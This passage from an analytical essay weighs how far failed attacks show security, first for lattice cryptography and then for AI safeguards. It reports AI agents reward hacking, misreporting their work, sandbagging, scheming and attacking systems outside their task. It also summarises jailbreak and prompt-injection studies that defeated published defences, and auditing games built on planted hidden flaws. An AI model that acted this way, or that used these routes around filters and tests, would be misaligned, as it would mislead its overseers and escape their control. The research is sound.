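Anthropic's failed search for an attack on unstructured lattices would be hard to interpret alone. Its success against structured lattices makes the failure more informative, because it shows that the models can find new quantum attacks on lattices. Suppose an outsider thought such a search had either a 30% or a 1% chance of finding an existing flaw, and considered the two equally likely. After the success, the outsider should consider the 30% figure thirty times as likely as the 1% figure. If they began by thinking there was a 10% chance that unstructured lattices had a flaw,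 the failed search should then lower that to 7.3%, compared with 8.6% without the success.

Even this small benefit assumes that the models were about as good at attacking both kinds of lattice. The successful attack exploits structure that unstructured lattices don't have, so the models may have no comparable approach for attacking those. Anthropic may also have spent much more time on one kind than on the other.

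The results support a wider gap in confidence between structured and unstructured lattices more clearly than they support a change in confidence in either kind. Anyone who already preferred unstructured lattices now has a better reason to, whatever they think of the absolute risk.

### A finder's failure to improve its own attack

Anthropic also said that it had tested whether the method could threaten widely deployed systems and found that the method could not. This shows only that Anthropic tried and failed, not that nobody could ever succeed, since CIRG expects improvements and nobody has published a result ruling them out.

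As the finder, Anthropic was in some ways best placed to try, because it knew the method before anyone else and could use models that others didn't have. But its models had sometimes stopped too early in their work on AES and HAWK, and outsiders can't tell whether a search ended because a model assumed there was nothing to find or because it had tried every idea.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that some improvement within reach of present ideas would make the attack practical. Anthropic's failure to find one reduces that to about 1% if its search had a 90% chance of finding it, but only to about 9.5% if the search had a 5% chance. Someone who considers the 90% and 5% figures equally likely should estimate about 5.5% until Anthropic publishes more about the search.

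Anthropic had been more open in July. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a commentary on the HAWK and AES attacks, mentions that the company released a description of the research process with them, and readers could learn how long the HAWK work took and what it cost. The commentary also found the two attacks very different in quality, a kind of judgement that such detail makes easier. Anthropic has not said how long the November attempts took or what they cost.

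CIRG's own work gives a little evidence about how far the attack can be improved. Its members, working independently, optimised the attack to estimate how much computation it needs, and their version still needed more than $2^{1000}$ operations. But they only wanted an estimate and had only two weeks. The next year of public work will be more informative, because many people can now start from the published method and most of them will publish any improvement they find.

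Anthropic might also be hiding a practical version of the attack, just as it is withholding the separate weaknesses announced on 5 December. But its explicit denial and its move to the new standards make concealment much less likely than an inadequate search.

### Whether lattices stood where they had before

After the refutation of Simon's attack in August, many people returned to their earlier opinion of lattices. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* concluded that the assumptions behind the two standards were where they had been in July. fprox added "update: No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* The notes to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, a Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode with a leading lattice researcher, describe a possible attack that "made everyone freak out for about a week".

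Three and a half months later, Anthropic published a sound attack on structured lattices. This one event is weak evidence that people should have stayed worried in August. Suppose two people each gave a 20% chance in July that a quasi-polynomial quantum attack of this kind existed. One treated Simon's flawed attack as no evidence and stayed at 20%. The other gave it a likelihood ratio of 2 and ended at 33%. Anthropic's result favours the second person's method by a factor of only 1.7.

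A better criticism of the August view is that confidence may already have been too high in July. Theoretical attacks on related problems were improving through the autumn. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026), published in September, extended a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a variant of the dihedral coset problem to more kinds of modulus. The algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of samples, far more than a real cryptosystem provides. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) covered another related case in November. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. None of these results threatens a system in use, but several groups were making progress independently of Simon's paper.

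Anthropic's attack is almost certainly not a repair of Chen's or Simon's. Both targeted lattice problems in general, so a working version of either would also have been an advance against unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no such advance against the mainstream systems. Its attack could still have borrowed a technique from Chen's or Simon's. CIRG's assessment doesn't cover where the attack's techniques came from, except to state that it is separate from the attacks based on OpenAI's refutation. If a later study found that it did borrow from either earlier attack, that would be a good reason to give serious flawed attacks a higher likelihood ratio, because it would show that ideas from a flawed attack can still be useful.

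### What to install

Ryan, writing for Trail of Bits, told people who already use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA, "Right now, do nothing." Continuing to use them adds no risk from quantum computers, but rushing to replace keys may lead to a mistake that exposes data immediately. Ryan told people still planning a deployment to watch for guidance from standards bodies, and thought it would take weeks or months to work out what the result meant for the standards.

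Two days later, NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI were among the companies that joined the NSA in urging speed. Most organisations that have not moved still use RSA or elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, as CIRG notes. Ryan's advice was mainly for people who had already moved.

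CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means a rank of 4 instead of 2 or 3, which increases the computation needed for both the older attacks and the new one. The higher rank would help less against a future attack whose computation hardly depended on the rank, and that is the improvement Aaronson considered most important.

Hybrids protect against such surprises only if their parts would not fail together. Many current systems combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, and Aaronson said that one reason there was no immediate danger was that lattice schemes are used in combination. That reason holds today, but the elliptic curve would add no protection against an attacker with a large quantum computer. This is why CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. NIST has already chosen HQC, which is built on error-correcting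 codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, and the two could be combined.

Government rules are starting to accommodate hybrids. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan NIST published in October for replacing the older systems. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size after 2030 and confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can qualify under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for approving cryptographic products.

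CIRG wants NIST to standardise more public-key systems, even less efficient ones. An unstructured lattice scheme is an obvious candidate, but its keys are much larger. FrodoKEM, the best-known example, has a public key of 15,632 bytes, compared with 1,184 for ML-KEM at the same security level. A key that size is a small burden for a laptop loading a web page, but may be too much for a smart card or a busy server.

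Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also argues for diversity, and suggests systems based on hash functions, arguing that they have fewer patterns for AI to find. Ben-Sasson runs a company that builds hash-based technology. The argument about patterns is doubtful, since an AI model has already improved an attack on reduced AES, which has no lattice-like structure. A better reason to use hash functions is that they rest on different assumptions from lattices. But they can replace lattices only for signatures, since they don't provide a practical way for strangers to agree on a secret key.

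All these alternatives are more useful if organisations can switch to them quickly. Both CIRG and Ben-Sasson therefore recommend designing systems so that one algorithm can replace another without a complete rebuild. This matters most for signatures and future messages. Changing the algorithm later will not protect messages already sent, because an attacker who has recorded the encrypted traffic can keep it until a better attack appears.

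## AI defences that were tested again by stronger attackers

The learning with errors problem doesn't change, so a failed attack on it today will still be evidence in ten years. AI models are much less stable targets. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests, lists five new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with dates between 10 and 18 November. Attacks on older models over the summer provide only indirect evidence about these five.

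Some evidence does carry over, because successive models from one company often share training methods and filters. Suppose half of what testers learn about each model's safety also applies to the next. After many generations, the total evidence about the current model approaches

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 2$$

times what testers gathered on that model alone, and it never gets any higher. If 90% carries over, the limit is ten times. A fixed hardness assumption has no such limit. Attackers lose less when a company replaces a model, since they keep their skills and can try all their old methods on the new one. If the old methods fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the developer may have trained the new model to resist exactly those methods.

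Outsiders also have less access to closed AI models than to cryptographic schemes. Anyone can download the ML-KEM specification and attack it independently for twenty years, but outsiders can usually reach a closed model only through the company's service, and the company can change the filters around it at any time. The security claims differ as well. A cryptographic claim covers every attacker with less than a stated amount of computation, whatever method they use, while a paper on an AI defence usually reports how often particular attacks succeeded, and people disagree about which successes matter.

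### Second tests of published defences

Work on image classifiers showed researchers how misleading these success rates can be. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier mislabels it. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against such changes that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. All seven had made the weakness harder for standard attack programs to find but had not removed it. The designers had honestly reported that those programs failed, but the programs would have failed whether or not the defences worked, so the failures were almost no evidence that they did.

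Designers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. But in 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated thirteen more defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers had largely forgotten these lessons when they turned to language models. Most designers were testing their defences against fixed lists of old attack prompts, or against general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested twelve well-known defences against stronger attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page to make a model that reads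 it act against its user.

The team had three kinds of automated attack and an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence it picked the attack it thought most likely to work. It assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and it checked the successes by hand. The automated attacks did very well:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of the best automated attack |
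|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injections | 96% |
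| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a second model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign. When Nasr and colleagues tried a standard benchmark's fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt, but attacks that used no knowledge of the defence still succeeded 76% of the time.

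People did even better than programs. On the subset of scenarios where the team compared them, human contestants succeeded 100% of the time and automated search 69%. But a scenario counted for the humans if anybody in the contest succeeded. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance, at least one of them would succeed more than 99% of the time. The result is good evidence that a large crowd finds attacks this program misses, but very weak evidence about a typical contestant. Relying on a crowd also makes testing expensive, because someone has to organise a 500-person contest again for each new defence. Programs that attack image classifiers are cheap, reliable and better than people, so anyone can rerun them on a new defence.

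The designers' own tests missed the weaknesses in all twelve defences, but the detection power of those tests can't be calculated from this result. Designers seldom publish a defence that fails its own tests, so the twelve leave out every weak defence that the tests caught. The result is more useful for estimating whether the next published defence would survive a serious attack. The rule that gave a company's eleventh product an 11/12 chance of success gives a thirteenth defence a 1/14 chance, or about 7%. This may be too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve and might have avoided harder targets. Still, the record is far worse than that of the post-quantum submissions, where three quarters of those that survived the first round remained unbroken almost five years later.

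A defence that fails against a determined expert may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors as part of a broader strategy because detectors block unsophisticated attackers. But the researchers reject any comparison between cryptographic hardness and a defence that a cluster of processors can defeat in a day.

### The defences that held in 2026

Other teams have had similar results, and several 2026 papers start from them. One of these, *Beyond Pattern Matching*, cites a study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published defences against prompt injection, each more than half the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Schwinn and Geisler also reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, with only three changes to an attack that the original evaluation had already included. A reader of that evaluation would have seen the attack fail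 and could not have known how close it was to complete success.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes combining detectors that work in unrelated ways, so that an attacker has to fool all of them at once. This should make attacks harder, for the same reason that independent tests are more informative than correlated ones. But it may not make them hard enough, since Nasr and colleagues also tested combinations of guardrails and their attacks still got through.

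The defences that have held up best work outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets the model had been instructed to protect. The attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed every secret within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defence that leaked nothing, over 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it.

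Those 15,000 attacks were not independent, because one program generated them all and used its earlier failures to adjust later attempts. The rule of three, which would otherwise put the leak rate below one in 5,000, therefore doesn't apply. The filter's design is a better reason for confidence, since an attacker who tricks the model must still get past the filter. Such a filter works best when developers can state exactly what it must block. They can do that for a password, but nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

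A smaller test in June led to a similar conclusion about Progent, a system that limits the actions an AI agent may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted to Progent and 2.6% afterwards, with a sample size of three. The drop is a reason for caution, because an adaptive attacker can still use the original attack, so the strongest adaptive attack can't do worse than the original. Either the difference is noise or the adaptation weakened the attack, and in both cases 2.6% isn't an upper limit on a good attacker's success rate.

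### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published one of the longest records of failed attempts on an AI safeguard. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get past a model's safeguards on a whole range of forbidden requests.

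In the first programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to all ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted information as detailed as an unprotected model would give.

Those hours of human testing were spent on a prototype that was not ready for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computation. An updated version refused only 0.38 percentage points more harmless requests than the unprotected model. Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, and the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Nasr and colleagues later criticised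 this kind of fixed test, and the human testing did not initially cover the updated version.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, letting anyone try to get past a protected model on eight questions. According to an unofficial summary of the *Constitutional Classifiers* work, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 interactions, and the system withstood attacks for five days. Four people then passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic considered a true universal jailbreak.

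This is less of a reversal than it looks. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, the chance that 183 similar people all fail is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{339}\right)^{183} \approx 0.58.$$

So the first programme would have had a better than even chance of a clean result even if its system had been exactly as weak as the one in the challenge. This calculation is rough because the two versions and the two sets of questions were different, and because participants probably know many of the same tricks, which makes their attempts correlated. Still, the first result seems too weak to have justified much confidence that a larger crowd would fail.

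People also disagreed about what should have counted as a failure. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic reasoned that making a dangerous substance takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working. Both views are reasonable, but they lead to different measures, because different tricks can each get some dangerous answers from a system without any one of them working on every question.

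Anthropic published a later version in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. The new system needs a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier Anthropic compared it with and refuses 0.05% of real traffic, so this time the red-teamers were testing a system suitable for production.

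By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing is compatible with a rate as high as one per 570 hours. At that rate, a thousand hobbyists who each spent an hour a week on the system would find almost two a week. More hours without a jailbreak would lower this limit, but only for people with skills and methods similar to the testers'. In February 2026, a month after the paper, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A thousand more hours of manual testing might have given no warning of this technique.

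### The time and money needed for a break

A team's hours without success would mean more if readers knew how long that team usually takes to succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published something close to this. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The institute could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Its posts up to late October 2026 give no newer figure of this kind.

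Failed attacks are much easier to interpret when we know how long success usually takes. If a team takes five hours on average to defeat safeguards of a certain strength, and is equally likely to succeed in any hour it spends, it would have only an $e^{-20/5}$, or about 2%, chance of failing for 20 hours against a new model whose safeguards were no stronger. A group of volunteers who needed 3,000 hours on average against the same safeguards would have a 37% chance of failing for 3,000 hours. Twenty hours of failure by the team would therefore be much better evidence that the new safeguards are stronger than 3,000 hours of failure by the volunteers.

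Attackers' effort can also be compared in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July test by the research organisation FAR.AI, which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs varied more than a hundredfold between the models.

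A month earlier, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) had reported a break of Fable 5, one of the two models that held. The reports don't necessarily conflict, because a jailbreak can work without being universal or reliable, and a company can strengthen its filters in the weeks between two tests without changing the model's name. But readers would form very different opinions of Fable 5 depending on which report they read, if they read only one.

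The $14,000 also measures something different from a security level in cryptography. When designers say that breaking a cryptosystem takes $2^{128}$ operations, they mean that every attacker has to perform them for every key. FAR.AI's figure is largely the cost of finding a jailbreak. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak, other people can use it for almost nothing until the company blocks it. The closest cryptographic equivalent is the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on finding its attack on HAWK. Those two costs are not so far apart, but a full-size version of HAWK is still far from breakable even with that attack.

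### What large contests measure

Public contests produce more attempts than any single team can make. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't deter them. Reputation may have deterred attacks on some post-quantum submissions.

Over 12 days in November 2026, the contest's 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models 157,308 times, or 2.8 times per hundred messages. The hardest model to break failed in 0.3% of attempts and the easiest in 11.4%. If contestants had divided their messages evenly among the 26 models, even the hardest one would have failed more than 600 times. In cryptography, a single break of that kind would be enough to reject a system, but here the models are ranked by how often they fail.

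Only 1,179 of the participants, about 26%, broke any model. That is a useful estimate of detection power, because the models are known to have had weaknesses. A single failure by a randomly chosen contestant would be weak evidence of safety, since 74% of contestants failed even with 26 breakable models to choose from. Ten such failures would be strong evidence if they were independent, since $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%. But the 26% is for breaking at least one model, and a typical contestant's chance against the hardest one must have been much lower.

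The successful contestants averaged 133 breaks each. Many of these were probably variations on a method that had already worked, so the 157,308 breaks may represent far fewer weaknesses. Fixing them one message at a time would be slow. A company could instead fix the common methods, which might quickly lower the attack success rate but still leave the system vulnerable to attacks the contestants hadn't thought of.

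Gray Swan also tests models on private benchmarks built partly from the contestants' attacks, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When the attacker seeks help with biological weapons, that chance is 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of succeeding.

The form of the attack can also affect how often it succeeds. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker kept trying. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. The rate fell for three Amazon models. As with Progent, this probably means that the longer attacks were poorly suited to those models, since a persistent attacker can always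 begin with the single message that worked.

### How a rate depends on its scenarios

The tracker's most widely reported result concerns reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing its task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

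GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences as large as those between the lowest and highest rates are unlikely to be due to chance. The exact rates are less certain, because repeating a scenario five times adds little information about other scenarios. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level.

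Other people's scenarios may differ from Gray Swan's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published two days after Fable 5.2 came out, reported preliminary results from a different benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's scenarios. Peralice at first suspected that the grading program was raising false alarms about Fable 5.2, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded so honest. A closer look showed that the descriptions didn't match the code. A less careful reviewer would have recorded a lower rate for Fable 5.2. Rates can also change when a model recognises that it is in a test.

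Sometimes the disagreement is over what cheating means. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess as a test of "your ability". A strong chess program was available on the same computer. The model used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned it. When Hoang specified that the moves had to come from the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of five games. The cheating rate in the first set of games is either 100% or 0%, depending on how one interprets "your ability". The model's silence about the program supports the harsher interpretation, although its behaviour under the clear rule is a reason to doubt that it was determined to cheat. Five games are also too few to rule out a cheating rate as high as 45% under the new wording.

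Audits of the same kind of task can differ by even more. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its records. The two percentages have different denominators, since NIST counted all attempts and Kouremetis only the successful ones. But the models in the later study passed 41.5% of attempts overall and 26.1% honestly, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of all attempts, which is still 50 times NIST's figure. The audits also used different models and methods of checking, and these differences could account for part of the gap. In July the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

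A record can also change quickly from one version to the next. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported in the summer that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model the testing organisation METR had tried in the same environment. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 1.1% on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have greatly improved its models, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not prompt cheating in the way METR's did. Finding out would require running both models on both sets.

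A high rate is still informative. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA mentions some evidence for this, an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

If that view is right, a high rate of cheating should be stronger evidence than a low one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of the models that would cheat in a high-stakes setting also cheat noticeably in a set of ordinary scenarios, and that only 10% of other models do. Noticeable cheating then multiplies the odds of high-stakes cheating by 6, while its absence divides them by a little over 2. Companies will want to quote low rates, but these are weaker evidence unless the scenarios include some in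 which a dangerous model would very probably have cheated noticeably.

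## Tests in which the flaw was planted, and models that may recognise a test

A safety test that finds no flaw means little unless we know how often the test finds flaws that exist. Researchers can measure this by training a model to have a known flaw, giving it to testers who don't know what the flaw is, and counting how often they find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The detection rate may not apply to flaws unlike the planted one.

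### The 2025 auditing game and its successors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model tried to please reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases even when this made its answers worse for users. The researchers also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, and finished within the roughly three days allowed. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

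This suggests that access matters, but four teams and one flaw are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The game also included no harmless model, so it didn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one. It couldn't be repeated with the same people once they knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

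| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second model that generates many varied prompts (three versions) | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse. The honesty tool led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Tools that read the model's internals did less well overall than the best prompting tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 game, because the successful teams there also had the training data. Internals did help a lot with particular behaviours. In one group of models, the agent uncovered hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 14 of 16 when it also had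 a tool that describes internal activity in words.

How the behaviour was planted mattered about as much as which tools the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

### Turning a detection rate into a likelihood ratio

Kaur's likelihood ratio for failed red-teaming campaigns also works here. If testers find a flaw in a fraction $d$ of flawed models and report one in a fraction $f$ of harmless models, a clean result favours harmlessness by a factor of $(1-f)/(1-d)$. *AuditBench* supplies $d$ but not $f$, because its agent had to make ten guesses whatever it found. Suppose somebody checks the guesses, always recognises a correct one, and wrongly confirms a guess for 10% of harmless models. With the best tool, the factor is then $0.90/0.42$, or about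 2.1, so a clean result would lower a 30% suspicion of a flaw to 17%. With chat alone, the factor is only 1.4. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, which would give a factor of 6.7, but at the average rate for the hardest group the factor is 1.2.

Repeating the search doesn't multiply these factors, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. Using chat alone, the agent noticed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If a model is equally likely to have either flaw, one run has a 60% chance of finding it. After a failed run, the flaw is probably the habit of agreeing, and another run has only a 32% chance of finding the flaw.

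False alarms can be a bigger problem than missed flaws. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute with partners. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It missed one and accused all three harmless models, so it was right about only one model in five. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it was right about two, which is still fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model harmless.

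Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of testers are too small a sample to estimate detection rates. But the game shows that testers can find plenty of suspicious behaviour without being able to tell which models are flawed. Training on one correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

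### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A factor of 2.1 applies to a real model only if testers would find its natural flaws about as often as they find planted ones. The factor falls to 1.3 if they find natural flaws half as often, and rises to 6.9 if they find them one and a half times as often.

Planted flaws may be easier to find because researchers usually add them through brief training on a single subject, which leaves clear traces in the model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, whatever the training method. The method still strongly affected how easily tools for reading internals could find the quirk. It was often harder to find when the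 researchers had mixed it into the model's original training data, as might happen naturally, and generally harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

But planting can also hide a flaw by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some published model organisms had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. One common tool for reading a model's internals worked better on the less damaged ones, so a natural flaw in an undamaged model might be easier for that tool to find than a planted one. Planted flaws may also be unusually hard to find because somebody designed them to be. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to sandbag, whereas a model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning. But such a model might also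 adapt to the testers and resist them better.

Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each auditing tool on models trained in many ways, and warn that a benchmark built with only one training method could create false confidence. Until researchers have more natural flaws to compare, a range such as 1.2 to 6.7 is a fairer summary of their results than the average.

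### Redwood's argument about scheming models

All the planted flaws so far were fixed habits. Testers are more worried about scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who oversee it. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that watching a model's behavior in tests could well prove that it is scheming but probably can't show that it isn't.

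Redwood, an AI safety organisation, imagines a developer who wants a test that stops 95% of scheming models and only 10% of others. A model that isn't scheming is then $0.90/0.05 = 18$ times as likely to pass as one that is (Redwood rounds this to 20). If the developer initially saw a 20% chance that the model was scheming, a pass would reduce that to 1.4%. Redwood thinks that behavioural tests might achieve a factor of 2, which would only reduce the chance to 11%, and that even a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach. Even a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time falls well short of the developer's target.

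The main reason for this pessimism is that a capable schemer might recognise a test and behave well until it was sure the situation was real. No test would then reveal the scheming. Training can make this worse, because a model already trained on artificial situations like those in the tests may have learned to be careful whenever a situation seems artificial.

A model that couldn't recognise tests might still pass them by misbehaving very rarely. Redwood assumes a developer can test about a thousandth as many inputs as the model will receive in use. Suppose the developer tests a million inputs, users send a billion, and the model does something disastrous on one input in a hundred million. The tests have about a 1% chance of catching this behaviour, but it will happen about ten times in use. Rare misbehaviour is less of a problem for disasters that the model would have only a few opportunities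 to cause.

Finding bad behaviour doesn't necessarily show that a model is scheming, because models that aren't scheming also make strange mistakes. A security hole in code a model wrote may be sabotage or carelessness. Searching harder doesn't help much, since a determined enough search will find some input that makes almost any model behave badly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked simulated open-source projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The model often noted in its reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, as they were. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 60 attacks are much weaker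 evidence about what it would do to real projects. But models from other companies had mistaken real surroundings for simulations, so the institute couldn't dismiss the attacks and is running further experiments.

### How often models notice that they are being tested

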